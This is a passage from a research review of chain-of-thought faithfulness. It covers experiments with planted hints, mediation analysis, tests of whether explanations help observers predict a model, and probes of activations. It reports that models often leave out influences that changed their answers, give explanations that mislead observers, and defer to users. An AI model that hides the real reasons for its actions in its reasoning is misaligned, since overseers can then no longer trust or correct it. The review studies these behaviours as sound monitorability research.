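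Lin and colleagues also trained models to act first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not influence the action. These models did better than models that reasoned first. The researchers point out that the two groups also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Still, reasoning text can evidently control an action even when the system could have acted well without it.

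*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) presents a method for auditing agents, but its experiment measures answers to questions, so it reveals less about the text's influence on actions. Khanzadeh reversed the first reasoning step in 30 texts from an agent based on GPT-4o, and the answer stayed much the same in 77% of them. The paper also gives separate rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics, which could not all come from only 30 texts. Khanzadeh takes the unchanged answers as proof that the reasoning did not cause them, but also observes that the agent often identified and corrected the contradiction, in which case it may have relied on the corrected text.

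Two studies rerun agents from an altered history. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in a failed run and repeats the rest to see whether the agent succeeds. The step may be a piece of reasoning or a tool call, so a successful repair isn't always evidence about the reasoning text. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) starts research agents partway through an earlier run that succeeded or failed, replaying its tool calls and their results along with its reasoning. An agent might do better after a successful start because it inherits good reasoning or good data. Similarly, if an agent choosing a supplier received both a new argument for supplier A and a new price list, a switch to A would not show which of them caused the switch.

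## Experiments that plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it

Editing a reasoning text can show that the text influenced an answer, but not what the text leaves out. To test completeness, an experimenter has to know of something that influenced the answer, and the easiest way to know is to put it in the prompt. The usual test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
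2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that favours a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning text admits that the hint played a part.

Suppose a model answers A, but answers C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. Experimenters discard the cases where the answer doesn't switch, because if the hint had no influence, the text has no influence to mention. For the supplier agent, the hint would be the remark about the manager, and the experimenter would keep the runs where it changed the order from A to B.

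This selection includes a few switches that would have happened without the hint, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. It also misses cases where the hint makes an answer much more likely without making it the model's first choice. Siegel and colleagues criticized such tests for this second problem.

### From early tests to current models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts they suggested an answer, and in others they arranged the worked examples so that the same letter was always correct. The models shifted towards the suggested answer or the repeated letter, but their reasoning texts gave other justifications and hardly ever mentioned the real influence.

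In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. As *Lie to Me* notes, the texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit such hints more often, their texts mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

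*Lie to Me* repeats the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers to questions on academic subjects, and the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier test. The paper suggests that the increase may reflect more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and changes to the model since then.

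Comparable figures for the newest closed models are scarce. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning text. No company reported all five indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend, which include scores on varied faithfulness tests. The companies' disclosures come mainly from private evaluations that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

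In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested closed models in December 2025. Across 11 models, the reasoning mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials, with rates of 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mehta counted every trial that contained a hint, including those in which the model ignored it and answered correctly, so these rates don't measure how often the reasoning left out a hint that influenced the answer.

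Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That doesn't follow, because the original question was still in the model's context, and a model could answer yes by rereading it even if it hadn't noticed the hint the first time.

### What counts as a mention

Deciding whether a text acknowledges the hint is difficult, and different methods give different rates. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, judged the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also checked the texts that the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each text relied on the hint rather than merely mentioning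 it, the rate was 69.7%.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | An expert's opinion that the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | A claim that the model chose C in a previous conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Tags that mark C as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | A note that the automatic grader expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
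| Unauthorised access | A claim that C comes from an illicitly obtained answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 cases the search and panel found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. A text of this kind might say that a professor favours C, work through the options, and settle on C for apparently independent reasons. It mentions the hint, so it is complete by the definition used here. But a reader who believed it would think the professor's opinion had made no difference, when the model would have answered differently without it. A high rate of bare mentions therefore does not show that the texts disclose the hint's effect on the answer.

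The choice of judge also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the search and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. Differences of this size between published studies may therefore come from the judges rather than the models.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a keyword search, *Lie to Me* found hint-related words in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The paper calls this suppression, which seems too strong because answers normally leave out most of the reasoning behind them. Still, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

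### Hints in emails and hints that help

An agent can encounter an influence outside the user's message. The supplier agent, for example, might learn what the manager likes from an email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this matters in 15 open-weight models. The models answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and had access to evidence of the user's outlook. The same evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either stated the user's preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history.

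The judge looked for a statement that the model intended to tailor its answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than a mention. Every model produced such a statement more often when the evidence was in the user's message, and more often when the evidence stated the preference outright. Moving the evidence from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate by 8 percentage points for one model and by 77 for another.

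Part of this gap may come from how Gema and colleagues selected their cases. They kept answers where the model took a stance with the evidence but had not taken one without it. This makes an influence likely, but an answer can also match the user's preference by chance, and then the text is not incomplete for failing to credit the preference. If evidence in tool results influenced the models less, more of the matching answers would be matches by chance.

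Gema and colleagues also told the models to state where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. The gap between the two locations narrowed in seven models, but in four of them mainly because the models more often followed evidence in the user's message without mentioning it. Telling the models that a system would review their reasoning made little consistent difference.

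Models also seem much less likely to mention helpful hints than harmful ones. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, gave six small models the right answer disguised as a user's guess. They examined 180 cases in which this turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the texts left out the guess, and 36% to 59% of those texts still gave a valid argument for the answer.

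Richards and colleagues say that these arguments did not produce the answers, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they never edited the arguments. The user's guess may have prompted the model to work through the problem differently, and this new reasoning may have led it to the right answer. The text would then be incomplete, but its argument would still have helped produce the answer.

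### Whether an omission makes the rest of the text false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025, revised 2026), Zaman and Srivastava make this objection to hint tests in general. They argue that any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out. A text that omits the hint is incomplete, but what it includes may still have influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the standard test with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares that marked the correct option in the worked examples and the hinted option in the question. In three small models, at least 80% of the texts did not credit the hint that had changed the answer. They then tested these texts in two more ways.

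One was their three-dot filler test, with the hint left in the prompt. The other was an unlearning test, which retrains the model to make one of its reasoning steps unlikely, then asks the question again without letting the model write any reasoning. If the answer changes, the step counts as relevant, and one relevant step is enough for the text to pass. The table shows results for two of the models on school science questions.

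| Model and hint | Switched answers whose text omitted the hint | Omitting texts that passed the filler test | Omitting texts that passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | 1,181 of 1,427 | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma 3 4B, metadata | 2,272 of 2,282 | 427 of 2,272 (19%) | 452 of 1,549 (29%) |
| Gemma 3 4B, black squares | 69 of 69 | 34 of 69 (49%) | 17 of 31 (55%) |
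| Llama 3.2 3B, professor | 158 of 161 | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, metadata | 160 of 160 | 76 of 160 (48%) | 43 of 76 (57%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, black squares | 95 of 95 | 58 of 95 (61%) | 33 of 34 (97%) |

The unlearning test could only use cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning text, so its totals are smaller.

The filler results support the objection. In many cases the model needed some text as well as the hint to produce the hinted answer, even though that text never cited the hint as a reason. But on a set of yes-or-no questions with metadata hints, replacing the text of a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, did not change its answer in any of 160 cases.

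The unlearning results are harder to interpret because the model writes no reasoning during that test. A changed answer shows that the model relies on knowledge stored in its weights and that the text expressed something related to that knowledge, but not that the written step influenced the original answer.

The judge in this study was also inaccurate. On 100 texts that people had labelled, it found only 31% of those that credited the hint, and only 36% of its positive verdicts were correct. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated both tests on only the texts with no words related to the hint. The results were similar, so the judge's mistakes do not explain them.

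A text that omits a hint can also be false, as when the supplier agent writes that it chose B for its price but the price made no difference. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes omission from fabrication and classifies the results of Turpin and colleagues as fabrication, because the models gave elaborate justifications for answers that superficial features of the prompt had determined. The hint test shows that the hint mattered, but it cannot tell the two apart because it doesn't show whether the stated reasons also mattered. To find that out, an experimenter would have to change those reasons too, for example by raising B's price.

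### Sampling the text many times

If a model leaves out the hint only because its text is selective, it might mention the hint on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated a score they call faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of responses that gave the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those whose text credited the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* randomly chosen responses omit the hint. Suppose 100 responses give the hinted answer and 10 of them credit the hint. A single response chosen at random then has a 10% chance of crediting it, but the chance that at least one of 16 credits it is 84%.

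With the professor hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the scores hardly rose for most models. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not metadata or black squares, as worth acknowledging. This is plausible, since people explaining a choice often cite an expert but seldom cite the question's formatting.

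They take the rising score as a sign of incompleteness and the flat one as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness. But the formula makes the score rise with *k* for any question on which the model mentions the hint sometimes but not always. A model that mentioned the professor at random in a tenth of its texts, and the metadata almost never, would produce a steep curve for the professor and a flat one for the metadata. The curves therefore show that models sometimes mention the professor and almost never mention the metadata, but they don't show why models omit either.

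The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly credited one text in ten, independently each time, it would wrongly credit at least one of 16 texts about 81% of the time. The flat curves show that it made such errors less often than this for at least some kinds of hint, but it may have made more of them when the hint was a professor's opinion.

The paper's abstract attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits. This experiment collected more texts rather than longer ones, so it did not relax those limits. It also does little to reassure someone overseeing the supplier agent, because that person has only the one text that came before the order.

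### Separating the direct path from the text

Mediation analysis separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text by combining the prompt from one run with the text from another. Suppose the supplier agent has a 0.2 chance of ordering from B without the remark about the manager, and a 0.9 chance with it. When an experimenter keeps the remark in the prompt but swaps in the text from a run without it, the chance falls to 0.55.

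The remark raised the chance from 0.2 to 0.55 even when the text was the same as in a run without the remark, so an increase of 0.35 came through the direct path. The remaining increase of 0.35, from 0.55 to 0.9, depends on how the remark changed the text, whether or not the text names the manager. For instance, the changed text might emphasize B's fast delivery and leave out its price.

Zaman and Srivastava measured the part that runs through the text slightly differently, by taking the hint out of the prompt and inserting the text from the hinted run. Suppose this gives the supplier agent a 0.4 chance of ordering from B:

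| | Text from the run without the remark | Text from the run with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the remark | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the remark | 0.55 | 0.90 |

By their measure, the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. The direct effect is still 0.35, so the two add up to 0.55, not the full 0.70. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the remark and the changed text are both present. This might happen if the case for B influences the model more when the prompt also contains the manager's preference.

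This analysis covered texts that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama 3 8B, while the direct effect was larger on two for Gemma. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was metadata, which states the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was black squares. Qwen-3-32B was an exception because its indirect effect with metadata hints was negative, meaning that the text it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

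These results show that a text can omit a hint and still carry part of its influence, so the omission alone doesn't prove that the text is a post-hoc explanation. They don't show which part of the text carries that influence, and it could be only the stated conclusion. An influence that the text never mentions is equally hidden from the reader whether it runs through the text or bypasses it.

### The causal picture behind the tests

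The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that these experiments disprove an assumption nobody should have made, that the question affects the answer only through the text. A text could accurately describe reasoning that also determined the answer directly, and a text that fully determined the answer could do so through a hidden code. People also leave influences out of their explanations, as the shoppers in the stocking study did. On this view, the experiments give no reason to dismiss reasoning text in general, and readers should start by assuming good faith.

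nostalgebraist originally said that Turpin and colleagues had in effect held the text constant while the answer varied, but later added a note calling this account confused. One problem with it is that a hint usually changes the text too, which may come to argue for the hinted answer. The hint could then have all its influence through the text, just as the simple picture requires, and the text could still omit it. Mediation analysis tests that picture better, since any direct effect contradicts it.

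The argument counters a general distrust of reasoning text, but it doesn't help an observer looking for one particular influence, for whom omissions matter more than additions. Suppose the manager's taste decided the order. If the text lists price, delivery, packaging and the manager's taste, three of those factors are irrelevant, but the observer has a reason to ask about the manager. The observer loses that reason if the text leaves out the manager's taste. Additions do some harm too, because a long enough list can make the factor that mattered hard to notice.

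An observer can sometimes infer an omitted influence from the answer itself. Gema and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, estimate how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preference. When it saw both the answer and the reasoning text, it scored a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasoning text contributed only one or two percentage points when the evidence was in the user's message, and no detectable improvement when the evidence came from a tool.

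### What one hint can stand for

Experimenters plant hints because they are easy to control and to recognise in the text, but a hint is only one of many possible influences. A model that always mentions a hint from a professor may never mention the order of the options or a preference it absorbed in training. Mention rates vary so much between hints that no single rate can represent the rest. Richards and colleagues accept that their experiment shows only that such omissions occur, not how often they occur without a planted hint. A more promising approach, which Gema and colleagues credit to Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), is to search automatically for features of the prompt that change a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning.

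Comparisons between models have a related weakness, because each model's rate covers only the answers that hints changed. In *Lie to Me*, hints changed the answer in 20.2% of trials for the least suggestible model and 44.6% for the most suggestible. The models' rates therefore cover different sets of questions, and a model that follows few hints may be following only the most persuasive ones.

Training can also affect whether a model mentions hints. *CRoS* (2026) describes a model rewarded during training for reasoning that affects its answer. In several of the paper's printed examples, this model mentions the hint, while a comparison model follows it without saying so. This suggests that rewarding causal relevance can also improve completeness, though the examples are too few to show how often it does.

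Even when a text mentions the hint, the mention may not affect the decision. The supplier agent could write "the manager likes B" because such sentences are common in purchasing notes, while the remark in the prompt influences the order directly rather than through the text. Deleting the sentence would then leave the order unchanged.

Mehta found signs that models report nonexistent hints. When told to look for hints and report them, the models appeared to report hints in every trial that contained one, but also in 68.2% of trials that contained none. However, Mehta's program counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice" as a report, so it would have counted "I notice no hints".

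## Experiments that test whether the text helps predict behaviour

Tests of explanatory faithfulness use an observer, which may be a person or another language model, and need no planted influence. The observer sees a question and the tested model's answer, and predicts how that model will answer a related question. The observer then reads the model's explanation and predicts again. If the second predictions are right more often than the first over many questions, the explanations helped.

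Suppose the observer knows that the supplier agent ordered from B, the cheaper and faster of two suppliers. The observer then has to predict which supplier the agent will choose if B becomes the more expensive one. The first order doesn't show whether price or speed matters more to the agent. If the agent wrote that stock is low and delivery time comes first, the observer will expect it to order from B again. The experimenter then runs the agent with the new prices to check the prediction.

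### Early tests

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early version of this test with 32 undergraduates. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another guessed from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Five automatic methods produced explanations, for example by listing the features that most influenced the output. The students predicted each model's outputs before and after seeing the explanations.

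Hase and Bansal balanced the models' correct and incorrect outputs, so that a student who gave the true answer every time would not seem to understand the model. The explanations had few clear benefits. One method raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the census data, and another by about 10 when students predicted the effect of an edit to the input. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

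In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. In their main example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. When an explanation implied an answer to a related yes-or-no question, the model gave that answer about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more convincing did not predict the model's answers any better.

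The 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanations. A control experiment at least shows that the content of the explanations mattered. When they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, the figure fell from 83% to 38%.

### Normalized simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* restores the missing comparison and adjusts for how much room there was to improve. Its measure is normalized simulatability gain:

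gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. On net, the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 40% to 58% also gives 0.30, although it is three times as large in percentage points. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made predictions less accurate overall.

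The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. For six datasets, the models made a yes-or-no prediction from a short description of a person: whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer will return, whether an employee will leave, whether someone has a high income, and whether a bank customer will open a deposit account. The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups.

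For the first six datasets, the related question was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. The researchers used real records because editing a record can produce an impossible person. An earlier method, which changed one feature at a time, had created a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. The researchers also made sure the records around each original had a mixture of true outcomes. They generated the car dilemmas separately. Five language models served as observers.

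On average, every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably give better explanations. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Normalized gain | Cases where all five observers were wrong with the explanation |
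|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The paper's statement that 5% to 15% of explanations are "highly misleading" comes from the last column. That label may be too strong for some of them, because an explanation counts if all five observers were wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it.

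Some errors also come from the models' own inconsistency, which no explanation could remove. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of about 78%, well above the 36% achieved with its explanations.

### A principle that failed when the sexes changed

In one of the car dilemmas, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". Observers therefore expected it to go straight on again when the men and women were swapped. Instead it swerved, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this pair.

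A preference for sparing women would fit both of GPT-5.2's choices, but its stated principle fits only the first. However, each model answered each version only once, and a model with no firm preference might have switched by chance. In another dilemma with equal numbers, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. Repeating both versions many times would show how stable the choices were.

Explanations helped much less with these dilemmas than with any other subject. The average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%. A model's explanations can therefore make prediction worse on one subject even when the average gain over all seven datasets is positive.

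### Which text the observers read

Nearly all of these results concern explanations that the models wrote for a user in their responses, not their reasoning text. The order of answer and explanation varied at random, so many explanations came after the answer.

The researchers tested reasoning text only for the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning text they could obtain. It also helped observers predict behaviour, but less than the explanations written for users did, so the range of 11% to 37% is not an estimate of how predictive reasoning text is. One possible reason for the gap is that the prompt asked for the important factors only in the explanation. Another is that the reasoning texts averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so observers may have had trouble finding the relevant part. Making a model reason more before it answered hardly improved its explanations.

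Hong and Roth (2026) more directly compared reasoning text written before an answer with justifications written after one in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered general-knowledge questions with yes or no and wrote each kind of text separately. A weaker and a stronger language model then predicted each model's answers to related questions. Later that year, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), they repeated the comparison with three small models that answered questions about a passage, using another question about the same passage as the related question.

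| Questions and observer | Gain from explanation written after the answer | Gain from reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, weaker observer | 31.5 points | 30.2 points |
| General knowledge, stronger observer | 15.6 points | 14.9 points |
| Questions about a passage | 2.8 to 4.5 points | 18.4 to 24.0 points |

On general knowledge questions, explanations written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning text. Chen and colleagues had also found no substantial difference between the two. The gains may be inflated, because the observers first decided whether they could infer an answer. Without explanations, the weaker observer scored 40.5% on one type of question, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. Part of its improvement may have come from attempting more predictions. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by requiring their students to answer every question.

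Reasoning text may have given such a large advantage in the passage experiment because it contained the answer to the related question. In both examples that the paper prints, the text appears to discuss that question itself. One question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the text says that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the observer can read off the answer instead of predicting it. If this happened often, the result doesn't show that reasoning about one question helps to predict the answer to another.

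Hong and Roth also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations. Their prediction accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. On these figures, the explanations mainly made people more confident, although Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people.

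### Prediction without causation

An explanation written after an answer cannot have caused that answer. If such explanations help observers predict a model's behaviour about as much as reasoning text does, then a text's predictive value is not evidence that it influenced the answer. Explanations written afterwards can be predictive because the same weights produce both the explanation and the model's later answers. A model that associates chest pain with heart disease will probably cite chest pain when it explains one diagnosis and give it weight in the next. It can do this without using any record or observation of how it reached the first diagnosis.

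Text from a different model can also help predict a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. These replacements produced gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the family of the model being predicted, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. About nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore available from text that had never been part of the model's computation. The passage experiment had a similar result for reasoning text. Llama's text raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions about Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models.

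Much of what observers learn must be about the task. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of tests for methods of explaining models, notes that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation of the correct answer will help predict the model's answers, even if its writer knows nothing about the model's internals. Such prediction might satisfy an interpretive account like Dennett's, but it wouldn't show that the model's own text guided its answers.

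The models' own explanations had a consistent advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. A simpler explanation is that models differ in what they emphasise. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short tenure, while Claude's listed salary, position, age and education. Each explanation probably reflects the factors that model tends to weight heavily, which makes it a better guide to the model's other predictions, whether or not the model has any access to how it made this one.

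### Causation without prediction

A text can also determine one answer and still be a poor guide to the next. Suppose the supplier agent writes on Monday that B is faster, and orders from B. On Tuesday the prices have barely changed, but the agent writes that A is cheaper, and orders from A. Reversing either text would change which supplier the agent chose, so both texts are causally relevant. But Monday's text doesn't help a reader predict that the agent will give more weight to price on Tuesday.

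GPT-5.2 may have behaved like this in the car dilemma, with the principle of inaction leading to its first choice and some other thought to its second. The failed prediction shows that the model does not apply the principle consistently, but not whether the principle produced the first choice. Testing that would require changing the text. The same is true of GPT-4's remarks about pork in Casablanca.

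*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the reasoning text omits information an observer would need to predict the model's behaviour. A user asked for a timeline of an alternative history and described Woodrow Wilson as "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts. The reasoning text contained plans for the timeline's wars and alliances, and may well have shaped them, but in 27 of the 30 attempts it didn't discuss how to portray Wilson. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking portrait appeared in only 3 of 30 attempts. A reader of the reasoning text could not have predicted this change, because nothing in the text indicated that the name mattered.

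### Different observers and different test cases

The size of the gain depends partly on the observer, because a strong observer can infer for itself much of what a weak one would learn from an explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the weakest observer's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The weakest observer still gained more when the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement (34% against 23%). The comparison is rough, because the stronger observer made only about a sixth as many predictions.

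Explanations may also correct an observer's tendency to predict too many changes. Without explanations, the five observers predicted a change of answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. The researchers count this in favour of the explanations. But an explanation might have the same effect on such observers merely by making an answer sound settled, without revealing what the answer depended on.

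Language models are also uncertain substitutes for human observers. In Hong and Roth's study, the models' yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, and the explanations raised the models' accuracy far more than people's.

The choice of related questions matters at least as much, because close and distant questions measure different things. For one Qwen model, the gain fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to differ. They prefer close questions because distant ones test other knowledge. For instance, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving both weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. *ALMANACS* argues for distant questions. If the test questions resemble examples the observer has already seen,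 it can predict the answers by interpolating between those examples, without understanding how the model decides.

The test cases also have to vary whatever an overseer is worried about. If every test case kept the remark about the manager, text that never mentioned the manager could still score very well.

Karvonen and colleagues chose harder cases by starting from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour and edited the prompt to find out what caused it. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared. The researchers then asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour in such cases and gave the explanations to five observers, but the explanations did not help the observers predict behaviour.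 The researchers suggest that their result differs from the positive one because their cases involved unusual behaviour in long, open-ended conversations rather than decisions about tidy lists of features.

### Training models to write more predictive text

If observers can score an explanation, developers can also reward it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* describes a method that does this for reasoning text:

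1. The model answers an original question and a related one.
2. An observer reads the original question, reasoning text and answer, and predicts the answer to the related question.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning text, up to ten times, until the observer gets it right.
4. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

In one set of experiments, the related question was the same question without a planted hint. The researchers scored the observer on detecting hints that had changed the answer and on not flagging hints that hadn't. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this combined score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the observer detected 12% of the influential hints before training and 87% afterwards, with few false alarms.

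In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, and added that they thought the answer was no. The untrained model noted the user's opinion but justified "no" by saying the offence was minor. The trained model first argued that the answer should be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. From the trained model's reasoning, an observer could tell what it would have answered without the user's opinion. The researchers did not intend the training to make the model less deferential, and it had no such effect.

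The gains were much smaller, about two points of observer accuracy, when another language model wrote the related questions, for example by asking about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, accuracy also rose for observers who saw only the answer, so the model had become more predictable without becoming better at explaining itself. Training on hints that recommend an answer raised the score for such hints from 34% to 72%, but the score for hints that warn against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than to describe its decisions in general.

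The reward also depends only on the observer's success. A text that describes the decision accurately could be rewarded even if it had no effect on that decision, so higher scores don't show that the trained model relies more on what it writes.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt of a finished conversation would have changed their own behaviour. After training on tens of thousands of examples, two Qwen models did this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. The Qwen models had probably learned this from the examples rather than by observing themselves. When the researchers trained two small models on the same data about the first model's behaviour, the second predicted that behaviour as well as the first did.

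Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

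## Evidence from inside the model

Most of the experiments so far change what a model reads, or compare what it writes with what it does. Researchers with a model's weights can also record or change its activations as it runs. They have used both methods to test whether a model chooses its answer before it starts writing its reasoning. If it does, the text might have little to do with the choice.

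### Probes and steering

A probe is a small program that predicts a model's behaviour from its activations. To build one for the supplier agent, an experimenter would run the agent on many orders, record the activations just before each reasoning text begins, and note which supplier the agent finally chose. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the agent will order from B. The experimenter would set the weights by training the probe on these runs, then test it on new ones.

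AUROC, a common score for probes, is the chance that a probe gives a higher probability of B to a randomly chosen run that ended in an order from B than to a randomly chosen run that ended in an order from A. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

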